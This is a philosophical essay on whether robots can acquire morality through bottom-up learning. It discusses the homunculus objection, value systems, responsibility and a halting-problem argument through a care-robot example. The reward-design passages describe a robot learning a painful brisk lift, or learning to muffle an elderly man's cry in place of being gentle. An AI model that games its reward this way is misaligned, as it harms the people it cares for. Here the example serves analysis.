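# Can robots learn right and wrong from experience? The homunculus objection and the need for human-like experience

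## What it means for a robot to learn right and wrong from the bottom up

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and philosophy that aims to give computers and robots some ability to make moral decisions. It took shape in the 2000s around a practical worry that Allen, Wallach and Smit set out in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006): hundreds of engineers work on a complex machine, and often none of them can predict what it will do in a new situation. They argue that the machine therefore needs its own way to tell acceptable options from unacceptable ones.

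Designers can try to write moral principles into a robot, or let it acquire moral behaviour through experience, more or less as a child does. Learning appeals to some roboticists because written principles work badly in untidy situations. Critics object that this approach assumes, without saying so, an agent inside the robot who already knows good from bad, and that the robot would need experience much like a human's.

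A robot that looks after an elderly man at home might lift him from his bed into a chair several times a day. It must not hurt or humiliate him. Even a mechanically perfect lift could humiliate him, for instance if the robot held him half-dressed in the air while a neighbour walked in.

### Principles built in, or behaviour learned

*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) divided the possible designs into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid ones, and the field still uses these terms. *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) explains them. In a top-down approach, the whole system evaluates courses of action according to an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or the golden rule. In a bottom-up approach, the designers create an environment in which the machine explores courses of action and earns rewards for praiseworthy ones, and the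 machine has to discover any moral goal itself.

A top-down care robot would hold principles such as "cause no pain" and "respect the person's dignity", plus a procedure for ranking possible lifts against them. These principles conflict when the man refuses to get up but staying in bed gives him sores. Somebody also has to spell out what "dignity" means for open doors and raised nightshirts. Allen and colleagues note that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions or none, and that an action's consequences continue more or less without limit, so no computer could add them all up. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a 2025 study, identifies the choice of principles as a main obstacle because it finds no ethical theory accepted widely enough for engineers simply to implement it.

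A bottom-up care robot starts without any principle about pain or dignity. It tries out lifts, ideally on dummies and in simulation before it touches anyone, and adjusts in response to feedback. If all goes well, it learns to wait until the door is shut and to lift people gently, although its program contains no statement about dignity. The feedback can come from a teacher, but some researchers instead simulate evolution by generating many variants of a program, keeping those that score best and using them to produce the next generation.

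Bottom-up learning and evolution are slow, and it is hard to say what they should aim at. In a 2007 lecture, Wallach asked how anyone would describe the survival of the "most moral". Allen and colleagues add that human upbringing is not a very reliable way of producing moral humans, so copying it might not produce moral robots either. Boyles (2024), in *Can't Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?*, raises a more philosophical difficulty, which goes back to David Hume. The learner collects facts about what people do, but those facts don't entail what anyone ought to do. For example, a robot that learns from the carers in one house learns what is usual there, even if that includes rough handling.

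"Bottom-up" is also now used more broadly. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that learn from large collections of human moral judgments, such as Delphi, which drew on 1.7 million annotations. Such a model can learn that people condemn leaving a patient exposed, even if it has never lifted a patient. The roboticists' version is more demanding because the robot has to learn from its own dealings with people.

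### Policy, reward, imitation and body

In most work on learning robots, a policy $\pi$ determines which action $a$ the robot takes in each situation $s$. After acting, the robot receives a number called a reward, $r$. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to maximise the expected sum of rewards, $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

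An invented example shows how much the robot's behavior depends on the reward. Suppose the designers give the care robot 30 points for a completed lift, take off one point per second, and take off 20 whenever the man cries out. A brisk lift takes 10 seconds and makes him cry out one time in four, so it earns an average of 30 − 10 − 5 = 15 points. A careful lift takes 20 seconds and makes him cry out one time in a hundred, so it earns an average of 30 − 20 − 0.2 = 9.8. The robot will learn the brisk lift and keep hurting him about one time in four. If the designers raise the penalty for a cry to 100, the brisk lift averages −5 points and the careful lift 9, so the robot learns the careful lift. Neither penalty discourages the robot from humiliating him, since a man who feels ashamed may well keep quiet.

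Somebody or something has to produce those numbers. Alcaraz's (2026) thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, treats Pinocchio as a learner that will do anything for a reward, with Jiminy Cricket as its external conscience. In AJAR, an earlier framework that the thesis builds on, a separate judging component assesses the learner's conduct against a moral value, turns the verdict into a number and combines it with the reward for the task. In the thesis's own hybrid design, a supervisor reasons about explicit norms while the agent it oversees learns by reinforcement. Alcaraz wants the supervisor partly because reward alone doesn't guarantee what a system has learned. For example, the care robot might have learned to hold the man in a way that muffles his cry instead of learning to be gentle.

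Imitation shortens the robot's learning. By copying how a nurse performs the lift, the robot avoids many bad lifts of its own, but it also copies the nurse's faults.

Embodiment means having a body through which the system senses, acts and can be affected by the world. The care robot has such a body, since it senses weight on its joints, its battery runs down, and the man can push its arm away. Wallach lists embodiment, emotions and social skills among the human attributes that moral judgment seems to depend on in many contexts, but leaves open how many of them a machine would need. A system that calculates financial benefits could perhaps do without emotional intelligence, but a robot in somebody's bedroom at least has to read emotional states.

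### From Turing's child machine to robots that grow up

The idea of raising a machine is older than machine ethics. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it until it has an adult's. Turing compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that programmers would find so little mechanism easy to reproduce. The education would take about as much work as a human child's. (Engineers might get away with doing it once. As Wallach points out, they could copy the software of one well-educated machine into the others.)

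Turing was writing about intelligence, and others later applied his idea to morality. Boyles suggests that Turing's child machine is the origin of the idea that artificial moral agents should go through something like a childhood, though Turing had symbol-processing programs in mind and machine learning now works quite differently. Much of the later dispute is about how much mechanism Turing's phrase "rather little" allows.

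Pitti (2018), in *Ideas from Developmental Robotics and Embodied AI on the Questions of Ethics*, applies Turing's proposal to ethics and argues that engineers should code no ethical rules at all. Because a robot encounters every situation through its bodily senses, Pitti argues, what it learns should take the form of connections between sensing and moving. In Pitti's view, ethics should grow out of the robot's whole development with people rather than sit in a separate plug-in module.

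In rough outline, the robot would first learn to predict how its own movements will change its sensations, which would let it distinguish the effects of its actions from everything else. It would then use the movements it can make itself to understand other people's. Pitti borrows this idea from the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, whose "like me" hypothesis holds that infants understand others' actions through the actions they can perform themselves. Once the robot could represent itself and others, it would learn ethical rules in their company, by imitation and by trial and error. On this account, the care robot would learn to associate strain on its own joints with resistance, use that association to interpret the man's stiffening, and learn from him and his family what they will not tolerate.

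Pitti proposes a programme but reports no experiment, and calls the cognitive architectures behind it "still speculative". Pitti's 2018 claim that no robot could even roughly recognise a scene is out of date, because robots now often use vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, to interpret what is in front of them. The method still carries a risk, though. Pitti accepts that the robot must be free to test hypotheses and sometimes fail, and a robot that fails while lifting a man may drop him.

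Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, defends building moral machines "bottom-up", but mainly uses the phrase in a different sense. Stenseke starts from a human practice, such as elderly care, with its existing roles and expectations. The builders ask what good care demands there, what capacities a machine would need to provide it, and whether present methods can supply them. If they can't, the builders should do something other than build a machine. Stenseke argues against picking an ethical theory first and then looking for a machine to run it.

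None of this requires the robot to have a childhood. Stenseke favours learning, and models virtues as dispositions that a machine can acquire through training. But the thesis also suggests that reward functions could play part of the role that preferences play in people, without any felt suffering. It therefore supports Pitti's case against theory-first design, but gives little support to the claim that a moral robot needs a body and a history of its own. The thesis also doesn't include a physical robot with learned morals, and Stenseke admits to never having got as far as the robot lab.

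### Behaving well, understanding why, and answering for it

We might expect such a robot to achieve moral behaviour, moral understanding or moral responsibility, and the difference matters. Moral behaviour is doing what is right, such as getting the man into his chair unhurt and decently covered. Moral understanding is grasping why that is right. Moral responsibility is being an appropriate target of praise or blame for it. People usually acquire all three together, so it is easy to confuse them when talking about machines.

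Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, offers a classification that helps to keep them apart:

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. The care robot qualifies as soon as it can bruise someone.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety. A limit on the force in the robot's arms would do.
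- An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, make sensitive decisions and resolve conflicts between principles. It could weigh the man's refusal against the risk of sores.
- A full ethical agent can do that too, and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard case.

Moor argues that robot ethics should aim at explicit ethical agents, which act *from* ethics and not merely according to it. An implicit agent can already behave decently over a limited range, so understanding first matters at the explicit level. Only full agents can be responsible in the full sense. If a robot is anything less, Moor says, we could hold it causally responsible and repair it. Allen and colleagues compare a machine that ignorantly causes harm to a toaster that catches fire, because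 neither deserves blame, though the designers might. They aim for machines that behave *as if* they were moral agents.

A bottom-up learner fits this scheme awkwardly. Moor says the virtue of implicit agents comes from their hardware or programming, not from habit, but a trained policy resembles a habit. Explicit agents have general principles that they adapt to particular cases. Moor allows that training a neural network might produce ethical insight, but a care robot could lift people well for years without having anything that corresponds to a principle. Moor's preferred test is to ask the robot to justify its decisions, which a robot that has learned only movements could not do.

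### The two objections, and the parts of a learner

The homunculus objection takes its name from the Latin for "little man". If a robot learns from good and bad outcomes, something must already have judged which outcomes are good and which are bad. If that judge is inside the robot, the explanation assumes the ability it is supposed to explain, and we still have to ask how the judge can tell good from bad.

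The other objection is that a moral learner needs experience comparable to a human's, above all of pain, need, dependence and social life. Stenseke has a sceptic raise this objection in an imagined dialogue. The sceptic knows that punching people is wrong partly from having felt how bad pain is. If the sceptic is right, nobody can build a moral learner without first solving many of the problems in robot perception, understanding and embodiment.

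The two objections bear on different things a robot might achieve. The homunculus objection concerns where the robot's knowledge of good and bad comes from, so someone could raise it even against a robot that behaves perfectly, on the grounds that all the understanding belongs to its designers. The objection from experience can concern either behaviour or understanding. A robot that has never been at anyone's mercy might fail to notice humiliation, or might notice it without grasping what is bad about it. Responsibility involves further conditions, such as free will, that neither objection covers.

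They also concern different parts of the machine. A bottom-up learner needs roughly the following. Learning from text is optional, and a strict follower of Pitti would probably reject it.

| Part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Value system, the first signal of good and bad | Outcomes of the robot's actions, such as a cry or a completed lift | A mark of better or worse that steers learning |
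| Bodily needs | The robot's own condition, such as battery charge or strain on a joint | A drive, meaning a number for how far that condition is from where it should be |
| Link to others | Signs of the man's state, such as a wince | An estimate of his state, and perhaps a change in the robot's own |
| Learning of norms | Praise, protest and correction from people | Expectations about conduct, such as closing the door first |
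| Recognition of situations | Images, sound and touch | A reading of the scene: he is half-dressed and someone is coming in |
| Learning from text | Written judgments and stories | Information about harm and shame that the robot has not lived through |

Pitti's account is least clear about the value system. Pitti's robot learns by reducing its prediction errors. But a robot could predict with complete accuracy that a brisk lift will make the man cry out, and that accuracy alone would give it no reason to lift him any other way.

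## The homunculus objection and how it can be answered

Nobody seems to have written a standard statement of the homunculus objection to moral robots. Philosophers of mind developed the general argument about human seeing and thinking, and fragments of it appear in writing about robots, so a full statement of the objection has to combine the two.

The usual example is vision. Light from a chair forms an image on the retina. If we explain seeing the chair by saying that something in the brain looks at that image, we must also explain how this inner viewer sees. A second viewer inside the first would need a third, and so on without end, so seeing would never be explained. The same regress arises if we explain how someone judges outcomes as good or bad by assuming an inner judge.

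### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, used a regress of this kind against what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that people act intelligently only if they first consider a suitable rule and then carry it out. By this account, a chef must silently recite the recipe before cooking, and a hero must inwardly hear a moral imperative before swimming out to save a drowning man.

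People can consider rules well or badly. The hero knows thousands of rules, including recipes and rules of logic, and needs good sense to pick the one about drowning men. If the legend is right, that good sense must come from an earlier act of considering which rule to consider. That act can also be sensible or silly, so it needs another before it, and so on without end, and the hero can never begin the rescue. Ryle finds a similar problem in applying the rule. The rule is general, but this man is drowning in a particular current at a particular distance from the shore, so the hero has to see how the rule fits. If he needed a second rule for that, he would also have to see how the second rule fits.

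Ryle concludes that people often act intelligently without first thinking about rules. People avoided fallacies before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning, and witty people usually can't state a recipe for their jokes.

For moral robots, this regress is a problem first for the top-down approach. A care robot that holds the principle "respect the person's dignity" needs something to recognize that the principle applies to an open door. A bottom-up learner doesn't consult a principle, because its policy goes straight from situation to action. So critics of bottom-up learning have to start the regress from the learning instead of the action, by showing that a robot couldn't acquire a good policy unless something inside it already knew good from bad.

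Ryle only partly supports the learners' side, though. He points out that when a well-regulated clock keeps good time or a well-drilled circus seal performs flawlessly, we credit the people responsible for them. For Ryle, intelligent agents apply standards to what they do, which includes being ready to correct lapses and to learn from other people's examples. A robot does something like this while it is learning, but if the engineers freeze its policy before delivery, it is arguably closer to the seal.

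### Dennett's ever less clever homunculi

Dennett's answer, in the 1978 book *Brainstorms*, was to accept the homunculi and make them stupid. Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, quotes the passage and still thinks it "basically right". A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the work among subsystems such as evaluators, rememberers and overseers, which are in effect homunculi. The programmer then divides each one into smaller and less clever ones, until they only have to do things a machine can do, such as pick the larger of two numbers.

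The regress stops because each level requires less ability than the level above. The viewer behind the eye was a problem because it had to see as well as the whole person does. A part that only detects edges in an image avoids this problem.

This answer remains unproven until somebody carries out the division. An engineer who draws a box labelled "harm evaluator" on a flow chart still has to explain how the box evaluates harm. Some followers of Ryle also reject the strategy itself. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who defended inner mechanisms in psychology, admitted in 1975 to being "in trouble" if it is a mistake to answer conceptual questions with mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle* refer to work by Julia Tanney arguing that Fodor's replies to Ryle fail. If Tanney is right, a complete list of a robot's parts might explain its movements without explaining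 what makes them moral. But the homunculus objection to learning claims only that a robot can't come to tell good from bad unless it already can. Showing how simple parts could together learn to do this would refute it.

Dennett now thinks that brain cells compete for energy and influence, and that he should have taken the division at least one step further, to the needs of single cells. In a computer, by contrast, every circuit gets its electricity whatever it does. Dennett suspects that this lack of risk is why people feel a computer could never care about anything. Extending the division to cells doesn't restart the regress, since a neuron, which he compares to a yeast cell, has no knowledge of good and bad. But it does suggest that a list of what the parts can do might leave out something about what they need.

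### The judge, the reader and the agent

Applied to moral learning, the objection comes in at least three forms, and an answer to one may leave the others standing. The inner judge argument is about how learning gets started:

1. A robot can learn from good and bad outcomes only if something marks each outcome as good or bad.
2. Only something that can already tell good from bad can do the marking.
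3. So before the robot learns anything, something inside it can already tell good from bad.

Premise 2 looks false, because a smoke alarm detects fires without any idea that fires are bad. The conclusion also assumes that the marking happens inside the robot, but a teacher could do it by pressing a button.

DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, comes close to accepting an inner judge. She says that to become a moral agent, a machine needs "a teleology toward the good" as well as a body, adaptive learning and empathy in action. If the robot must aim at the good before it can learn, it needs the inner judge, but there is no circularity if it can acquire that aim by learning.

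The inner reader argument is about meaning:

1. Inside the robot, a signal is only a number or a voltage.
2. It means "harm" only to someone who interprets it as harm.
3. An interpreter inside the robot would already have to understand harm, and an interpreter outside would leave the robot without any understanding of its own.
4. So a robot can't come to understand harm by learning from signals.

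Davenport (2014) replies to the objection in a footnote to *Moral Mechanisms*. On his account, a state inside an agent represents something, and means something to the agent, to the extent that it helps the agent make correct predictions. If a number in the care robot rises just before the man cries out, and the robot uses it to anticipate the cry, then the number is about the cry without anyone having to read it.

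That works well enough for moral behaviour but less well for understanding, because the number predicts crying. Crying is only sometimes a sign of harm, and predicting it correctly doesn't make it bad. Pitti's robot has the same problem.

The inner agent argument is about choice:

1. Conduct is moral only if an agent chooses it.
2. A robot's conduct comes from its parts, and none of the parts chooses anything.
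3. So either there is a further agent inside the robot, or its conduct isn't moral.

Someone who wrote to the website AskPhilosophers raised the same worry about human beings, asking whether morality still exists if there is no homunculus to make the "good" or "bad" decision. In one of Ryle's examples, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices, then asks where the university is. The visitor has already seen it, because the university is the way those things are organised. Someone who searches a brain or a robot for the part that chooses may be making the same mistake, since choosing could be something the whole does. So the absence of such a part doesn't prove that a person or robot can't choose. Whether any actual robot does choose is a separate question, and there are other reasons to doubt it, which concern where the robot's values came from.

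### A test, and a robot that learns to let go

We can turn Dennett's answer into a test for a hidden homunculus. We first state the ability that the learning should explain. Then we list the robot's parts as they are before this learning begins, and write down what each part must already be able to do. If every part needs less than that ability, and the simplest parts do jobs that obviously take no understanding, the explanation isn't circular. If any part needs the whole ability, that part is a homunculus and the explanation is circular.

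Suppose the care robot holds the elderly man's forearm to steady him, and has to learn to loosen its grip when he cries out. Each time he does, it can hold on or loosen. One second later it gets a score $r$, which is −1 if he is still crying out and 0 if he has stopped. It stores a value $V$ for each option, starting at 0, and after trying an option it updates that option's value:

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.5\,(r - V)$$

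At the first cry the two values are equal, so the robot picks at random. Suppose it holds on. The man keeps crying out, the score is −1, and the value of holding on drops to −0.5. At the next cry the robot compares −0.5 with 0 and loosens its grip. The man stops crying out, the score is 0, and the value of loosening stays at 0. From then on the robot loosens its grip when he cries out, at least as long as doing so makes him stop.

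| Part, before this learning | What it must already do | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Cry detector | Tell cries from other sounds | Engineers, using recordings that people had labelled |
| Scorer | Give −1 if the detector is on, and 0 if it is off | The designer who chose the numbers |
| Memory | Keep two numbers | Engineers |
| Updating rule | Subtract, halve and add | Engineers |
| Chooser | Pick the larger of two numbers, or either if they are equal | Engineers |

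The chooser does the same job that Dennett gives as an example of one simple enough for a machine. The cry detector has the hardest job, because it has to distinguish the man's cries from his laughter and from the television. But that doesn't require knowledge that hurting him is bad, since a torturer could use the same detector. If the designer changed the −1 to +1, the same five parts would learn to hold on whenever the man cried out. No part of the robot contains the knowledge that hurting people is bad, and the nearest thing to it is the designer's choice of −1 rather than +1.

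This robot passes, but mainly because it has learned so little. It lets go of the man even when he cries out because he is losing his balance, and it doesn't react if he winces in silence. To handle such cases, a designer might replace the cry detector with a "harm recogniser" that responds to any harm, including silent humiliation, but that part would have to do nearly everything we wanted the robot to learn. The new robot fails the test until somebody shows how the recogniser works. Splitting it into a "harm finder" and a "harm weigher" wouldn't be enough, because the finder would still need to know what counts as harm.

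This is why the ability has to be stated first. "Lets go when someone cries out" and "avoids hurting people" are very different abilities, and a parts list that explains the first may explain almost nothing about the second. The list should also describe the robot before the learning in question. After training, the robot contains numbers that make it more likely to let go, and a critic who counted those as prior knowledge would be treating the result of learning as its starting point.

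### Built-in dispositions and designers

A critic might say that the homunculus has only moved from the robot to its designer. The objection has some force, but a designer outside the robot doesn't make the explanation circular. The designer learned good from bad as people ordinarily do. How people do that is a hard question for psychology, but it is separate from how the robot learned to loosen its grip. The critic's real complaint is that the understanding belongs to the designer and not the robot.

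The Alignment Forum post *free agents* makes this complaint, arguing that even if an agent followed the rule "Do not harm any human" perfectly, its behaviour would rest on the designer's understanding of good and bad. The post therefore proposes an agent that uses what it has learned about reasoning to revise its own standard of evaluation. The designer still has to choose the initial standard, and the discussion under the post is largely about how much that choice matters. One commenter calls the initial standard "extremely central". The post's author expects agents with different starting points to converge to some extent, but doesn't know how far, and suggests experiments with different environments and starting biases. The less such agents converge, the more of their morality we should credit to their designers. Another commenter objects that the proposal only replaces the search for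 a safe goal with the search for a process that learns one.

A built-in disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as pulling back from heat, without having to judge whether the response is good. Bottom-up learners need such dispositions. Pitti proposes coding no ethical rules, but the robot still starts with a tendency to reduce its errors. Similarly, Davenport thinks that human morals aren't innate, but that evolution has given people a propensity to learn moral behaviour quickly.

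*The Virtuous Machine* (2018) draws on Aristotle and proposes starting with a machine that has an innate capability to form character through learning and habituation. Whether this capability hides a homunculus depends on what it includes. Building in a tendency to repeat whatever people reward assumes little, but building in a sense of which habits are worth forming would supply most of what Aristotle's learner was trying to acquire. The same question arises for Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), who propose "intrinsically moral robots" that learn from a bodily starting point to distinguish right from wrong by themselves. We would need to know how much of that distinction is already built into the robot's body.

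A robot's value system could be either a harmless, shrunken homunculus or a full-sized one, depending on how much its designers require it to do.

### Who chose the robot's values?

Even if we don't need to find a little chooser inside the machine, we might still say that the robot's conduct isn't its own, because other people made it what it is. Davenport rejects this by separating three levels in a learning robot: the hardware, the learning mechanism that runs on it, and the rules the robot picks up from its dealings with the world. He holds manufacturers responsible for the hardware and learning mechanism working correctly, and programmers responsible for any rules they enter. But if the robot learns the rules from experience, Davenport says, only the robot is to blame for them. He compares it to a child who is "programmed" by parents and schools and whom we later hold responsible as an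 adult.

His three levels are useful, but the line between the second and the third is less clear than he needs. He says what a robot learns depends solely on its chance encounters. But whether the care robot learned the brisk lift or the careful one depended on the penalty its designers set for a cry. So the designers share responsibility for the learned rules, even if they never wrote or foresaw them.

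Davenport also replies more generally by dropping the demand for an inner chooser. He takes morality to be about the well-being of a group, and would rather ask whether an act fits the group's norms than whether the agent is moral. Some philosophers say that a search-and-rescue dog isn't acting morally because it lacks the right intention. Davenport answers that we reward the dog anyway, and that since we can rarely inspect anyone's intentions, we should give robots the same benefit of the doubt we give people. This is a reasonable way to assess behaviour, but a weak case for blaming robots, since we can inspect a robot's reward function and see who wrote it.

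Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argue that robots can't be responsible even if engineers give them every capacity that moral agents have, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values. They rely on a story by Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth is equally talented, but after years of reflection she values many other things more than work. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed to give her Ann's values. Beth now works just as hard, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Most people feel that Ann runs her own life and Beth doesn't, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way. If that is right, autonomy depends partly on how someone acquired their values.

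Hakli and Mäkelä think that engineering a robot's values is more like brainwashing Beth than like raising Ann. Bottom-up learning doesn't avoid this, because a robot needs an objective, such as a reward function to maximise, before it can do anything, including learn. Somebody else installs that objective, it guides everything the robot learns afterwards, and the robot can't get rid of it. They contrast this with a soldier's son who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary, but later rejects those values and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that we could tell the same story about a robot. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they add that if robots can't be moral agents, robots can't be partially responsible either.

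Hakli and Mäkelä's objection isn't really a homunculus objection, because they don't claim that anything is missing inside the robot, so listing the robot's parts doesn't answer it. Philosophers have replied in other ways. Harry Frankfurt holds that responsibility depends on the kind of agent someone is now, however they became it, so he must accept that Beth is responsible for her new life. John Martin Fischer treats brainwashing and design differently, because brainwashing overrides values that a person already had, while a newly designed agent had none.

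*Artificial Moral Agency*, Zacharus Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, defends a middle position. Gudmunsen argues that agents aren't responsible for an action if its "causal source" is something another agent did. The causal source is, roughly, the earlier factor with the strongest and most reliable connection to the action. Human parents influence what their children do, but evolution, chance and the children's own reasoning normally matter more. A robot's actions, however, usually do have their causal source in its designer's decisions. Gudmunsen concludes that no existing artificial system could be responsible, and that the best hope of producing one that could be is to let artificial agents evolve. Today's "evolutionary" programming methods probably don't qualify, because the designers still control too much. A later article, *Designing responsible agents* (Gudmunsen,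 2025), argues that designed agents can be responsible on all the mainstream theories of responsibility.

The weakest part of Hakli and Mäkelä's argument seems to be their claim that the source of the compulsion doesn't have to be an agent. People can't get rid of their taste for sugar and salt, which evolution gave them before they had any say in the matter. If unchosen and permanent desires undermine a robot's responsibility whatever their source, it is hard to see why they don't undermine ours. Gudmunsen avoids this problem by counting only the influence of other agents. But this implies that if Beth had acquired Ann's values by passing through a freak electrical field, without the dean's involvement, she would be responsible for living by them. Gudmunsen accepts that result, though many readers probably won't.

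The dispute is about responsibility. A robot with installed values might still handle the man gently every time, and Hakli and Mäkelä grant for the sake of argument that it might also understand why it should.

### The argument from the halting problem

A 2024 mathematical argument against moral machines is aimed specifically at those that infer their moral principles from the bottom up. It starts from Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose there were such a program, $H$. Then we could write a program $D$ that uses $H$ to check whether $D$ itself will stop, then runs forever if $H$ outputs "it stops" and stops if $H$ outputs "it runs forever". Either way $H$ is wrong, so $H$ can't exist.

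In the 2024 argument, this applies to a military drone that has to choose between two actions. Nobody can guarantee that its moral reasoning will end, so it may never decide. The argument's conclusion is that the drone isn't a moral agent, because it can't reach a decision in every case.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support that conclusion. It rules out a single method for deciding whether any given program stops. Engineers can still prove that a particular program stops, and they can easily write one that does. The robot that learns to let go only compares two numbers. A robot with more complicated reasoning could have a timer that interrupts it after two seconds and makes it take the safest action it has found so far. It might then act on unfinished reasoning, which is a real drawback, but people in a hurry do the same. Davenport notes that time pressure often forces any agent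 to settle for an option that merely looks acceptable.

Requiring a moral agent to be able to reach a decision in every possible case would also exclude humans, who sometimes dither until it is too late. And if human thinking is a kind of computation, as Davenport believes, the halting problem applies to people as much as to drones. Someone who wants to exclude only machines has to show, without help from the theorem, that human thinking isn't computation.

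Checking whether other machines are moral is a separate matter. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) treats being moral as a trait of machines and offers a definition without claiming it is the right one. Even if no inspector could sort every possible machine into moral and immoral ones, that limit on inspection wouldn't prevent a particular robot from behaving morally or stop engineers from proving useful things about it.

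In practice, shortages of time and computing power are likely to matter more. Stenseke analyses how computational resources enable and constrain ethical decisions. A care robot that needs a minute to work out whether its grip is hurting someone has a serious moral defect, even though its program is certain to finish.

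## Where the first signal of good and bad comes from

A care robot on its first day can move its arms in thousands of ways and record what follows each movement. The records alone won't change how it behaves, because nothing in them ranks one result above another. The designer of the robot that learned to let go provided a ranking by scoring continued crying as −1. To learn more than this, a robot needs scores for many more outcomes.

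A robot's value system supplies its first signals of good and bad. In *New Robotics*, Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard (2005) include the value system among their principles for designing robots because it explains why a robot does anything at all. They call a value system explicit if it marks things as good or bad with an internal signal that changes how the robot learns. Value can also be implicit. For example, a robot might strengthen the connection between any two of its artificial neurons that are active together. It will then pick up correlations, and an observer can see that this is useful, although nothing inside the robot marks it as good. In 2005 they knew of no generally accepted way to build a value system.

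"Value" can mean very little in this literature. Merrick (2010) uses "value system" for whatever determines which events stand out for a robot. *Novelty and Reinforcement Learning in the Value System of Developmental Robots* describes a system that helps a robot choose where to look by imitating habituation, animals' tendency to stop responding to repeated events. A robot with only that system would treat an unfamiliar scream and unfamiliar wallpaper as about equally important.

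A robot would learn very slowly from a single distant reward, such as a point for every month the elderly man stays well. As *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) explains, the robot would have to stumble on a long series of unrewarded actions before it earned the point. Rewards for curiosity can keep it exploring in the meantime, but somebody still has to choose the distant reward, and the paper treats that choice as the more fundamental problem.

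### Rutkowska's ghost

The term "value system" comes from the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, who thought that a brain develops by a kind of natural selection among its connections. It produces many patterns of activity and strengthens those that work, so something has to identify the ones that work. In an example from Edelman's group, a baby flails its arm, and a value system becomes active whenever the hand comes near a toy. That signal strengthens the connections that were active at that moment, and the baby gradually learns to reach. The method works for both long and short arms because the value system contains no instructions for moving them. By Dennett's standard this is an acceptable homunculus, since detecting that a hand is near a toy takes much less ability than reaching for it.

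Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier brought the idea into robotics in their 1999 book *Understanding Intelligence*. They wrote that an autonomous agent needs a means of "judging" what is good for it, and that a value system provides one. The developmental psychologist Julie Rutkowska had already asked in 1997 whether such a system was a "vestigial ghost in the machine", using Ryle's name for a mind that sits inside the body and operates it. Pfeifer and Scheier belonged to a school that had removed the central planner from the robot and wanted intelligence to come from the body's interaction with the world. Rutkowska suspected that the value system was a remnant of that planner.

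Rohde and Di Paolo (2006) argue in *"Value Signals" and Adaptation* that a value system of this kind applies fixed criteria to a fixed set of sensor readings, so it fails if the sensors fail and can't deal with anything its designers didn't foresee. They add that the rest of the robot has no values of its own and follows the signal regardless, so it can't detect when the signal goes wrong.

Pfeifer and Scheier saw a trade-off in how specific a robot's value system should be. A very specific one leaves the robot little flexibility, and a very general one doesn't constrain its behaviour enough. For the care robot, "keep the pressure on his forearm below a set limit" is specific, and sensors can measure the pressure, but the rule doesn't cover whether the door is open.

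Designers seem to have two ways to make the signal more general, and each has a drawback. Novelty is general and easy to compute, but it gives the robot no reason to prefer kindness to cruelty. "Things are going well for him" is also general and would constrain the robot in the right way, but a part that could detect it would have the same problem as the "harm recogniser" that failed the homunculus test. This makes the homunculus objection a practical problem for designers. They want a signal that is simple enough to build and still covers what matters, and nobody has shown that one exists for morality.

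### An agent that estimates its own success

Rohde and Di Paolo used a simulated agent to explore what a value signal might be like if it developed together with the behaviour it evaluates. The agent is a disc with two wheels and two light sensors, one facing 60 degrees left and the other 60 degrees right. Each sensor covers half a circle, so their ranges overlap in front. A sensor outputs 1 if the light is in its range and 0 otherwise, so the agent can't measure brightness or distance.

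The agent has to approach a series of lights that appear at random places. It also has to output a number, $E$, that rises as it gets closer. Rohde and Di Paolo bred the small neural networks that control such agents, keeping the best third of 30 in each generation and mutating them. Each agent's score was

$$F = F_D \cdot F_E + 0.001\,F_D$$

where $F_D$ measures how much of the distance to each light the agent closes and $F_E$ measures how well $E$ follows that distance. Because the main term is a product, an agent that is good at only one task scores almost nothing. The small second term lets evolution start with light seeking alone.

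The network they describe in detail is very simple. It has little or no memory, and its estimate depends only on which sensors are on.

| Sensors that detect light | What the agent does | Estimate $E$ | When this usually happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Drives slowly forward, turning slightly right | About 0 | Before it has found the light |
| Right only | Turns right more sharply | About 0 | Before it has found the light |
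| Both | Drives almost straight | About 0.5 | On the way |
| Left only | Turns left | About 0.8 | Mostly when it is circling the light |

As a judgment, this means "light on the left is good, and light only on the right is as bad as darkness", which makes no sense on its own. Yet $E$ tracks the distance very closely because of how the agent moves. The agent turns right until its left sensor detects the light, and that sensor then stays on. It approaches in nearly straight stretches, with small left turns whenever the light slips out of the right sensor's range. The stretches get shorter as it comes closer, so it spends more time with only the left sensor on, and the average estimate rises. When it arrives, it circles anticlockwise with the light always on its left.

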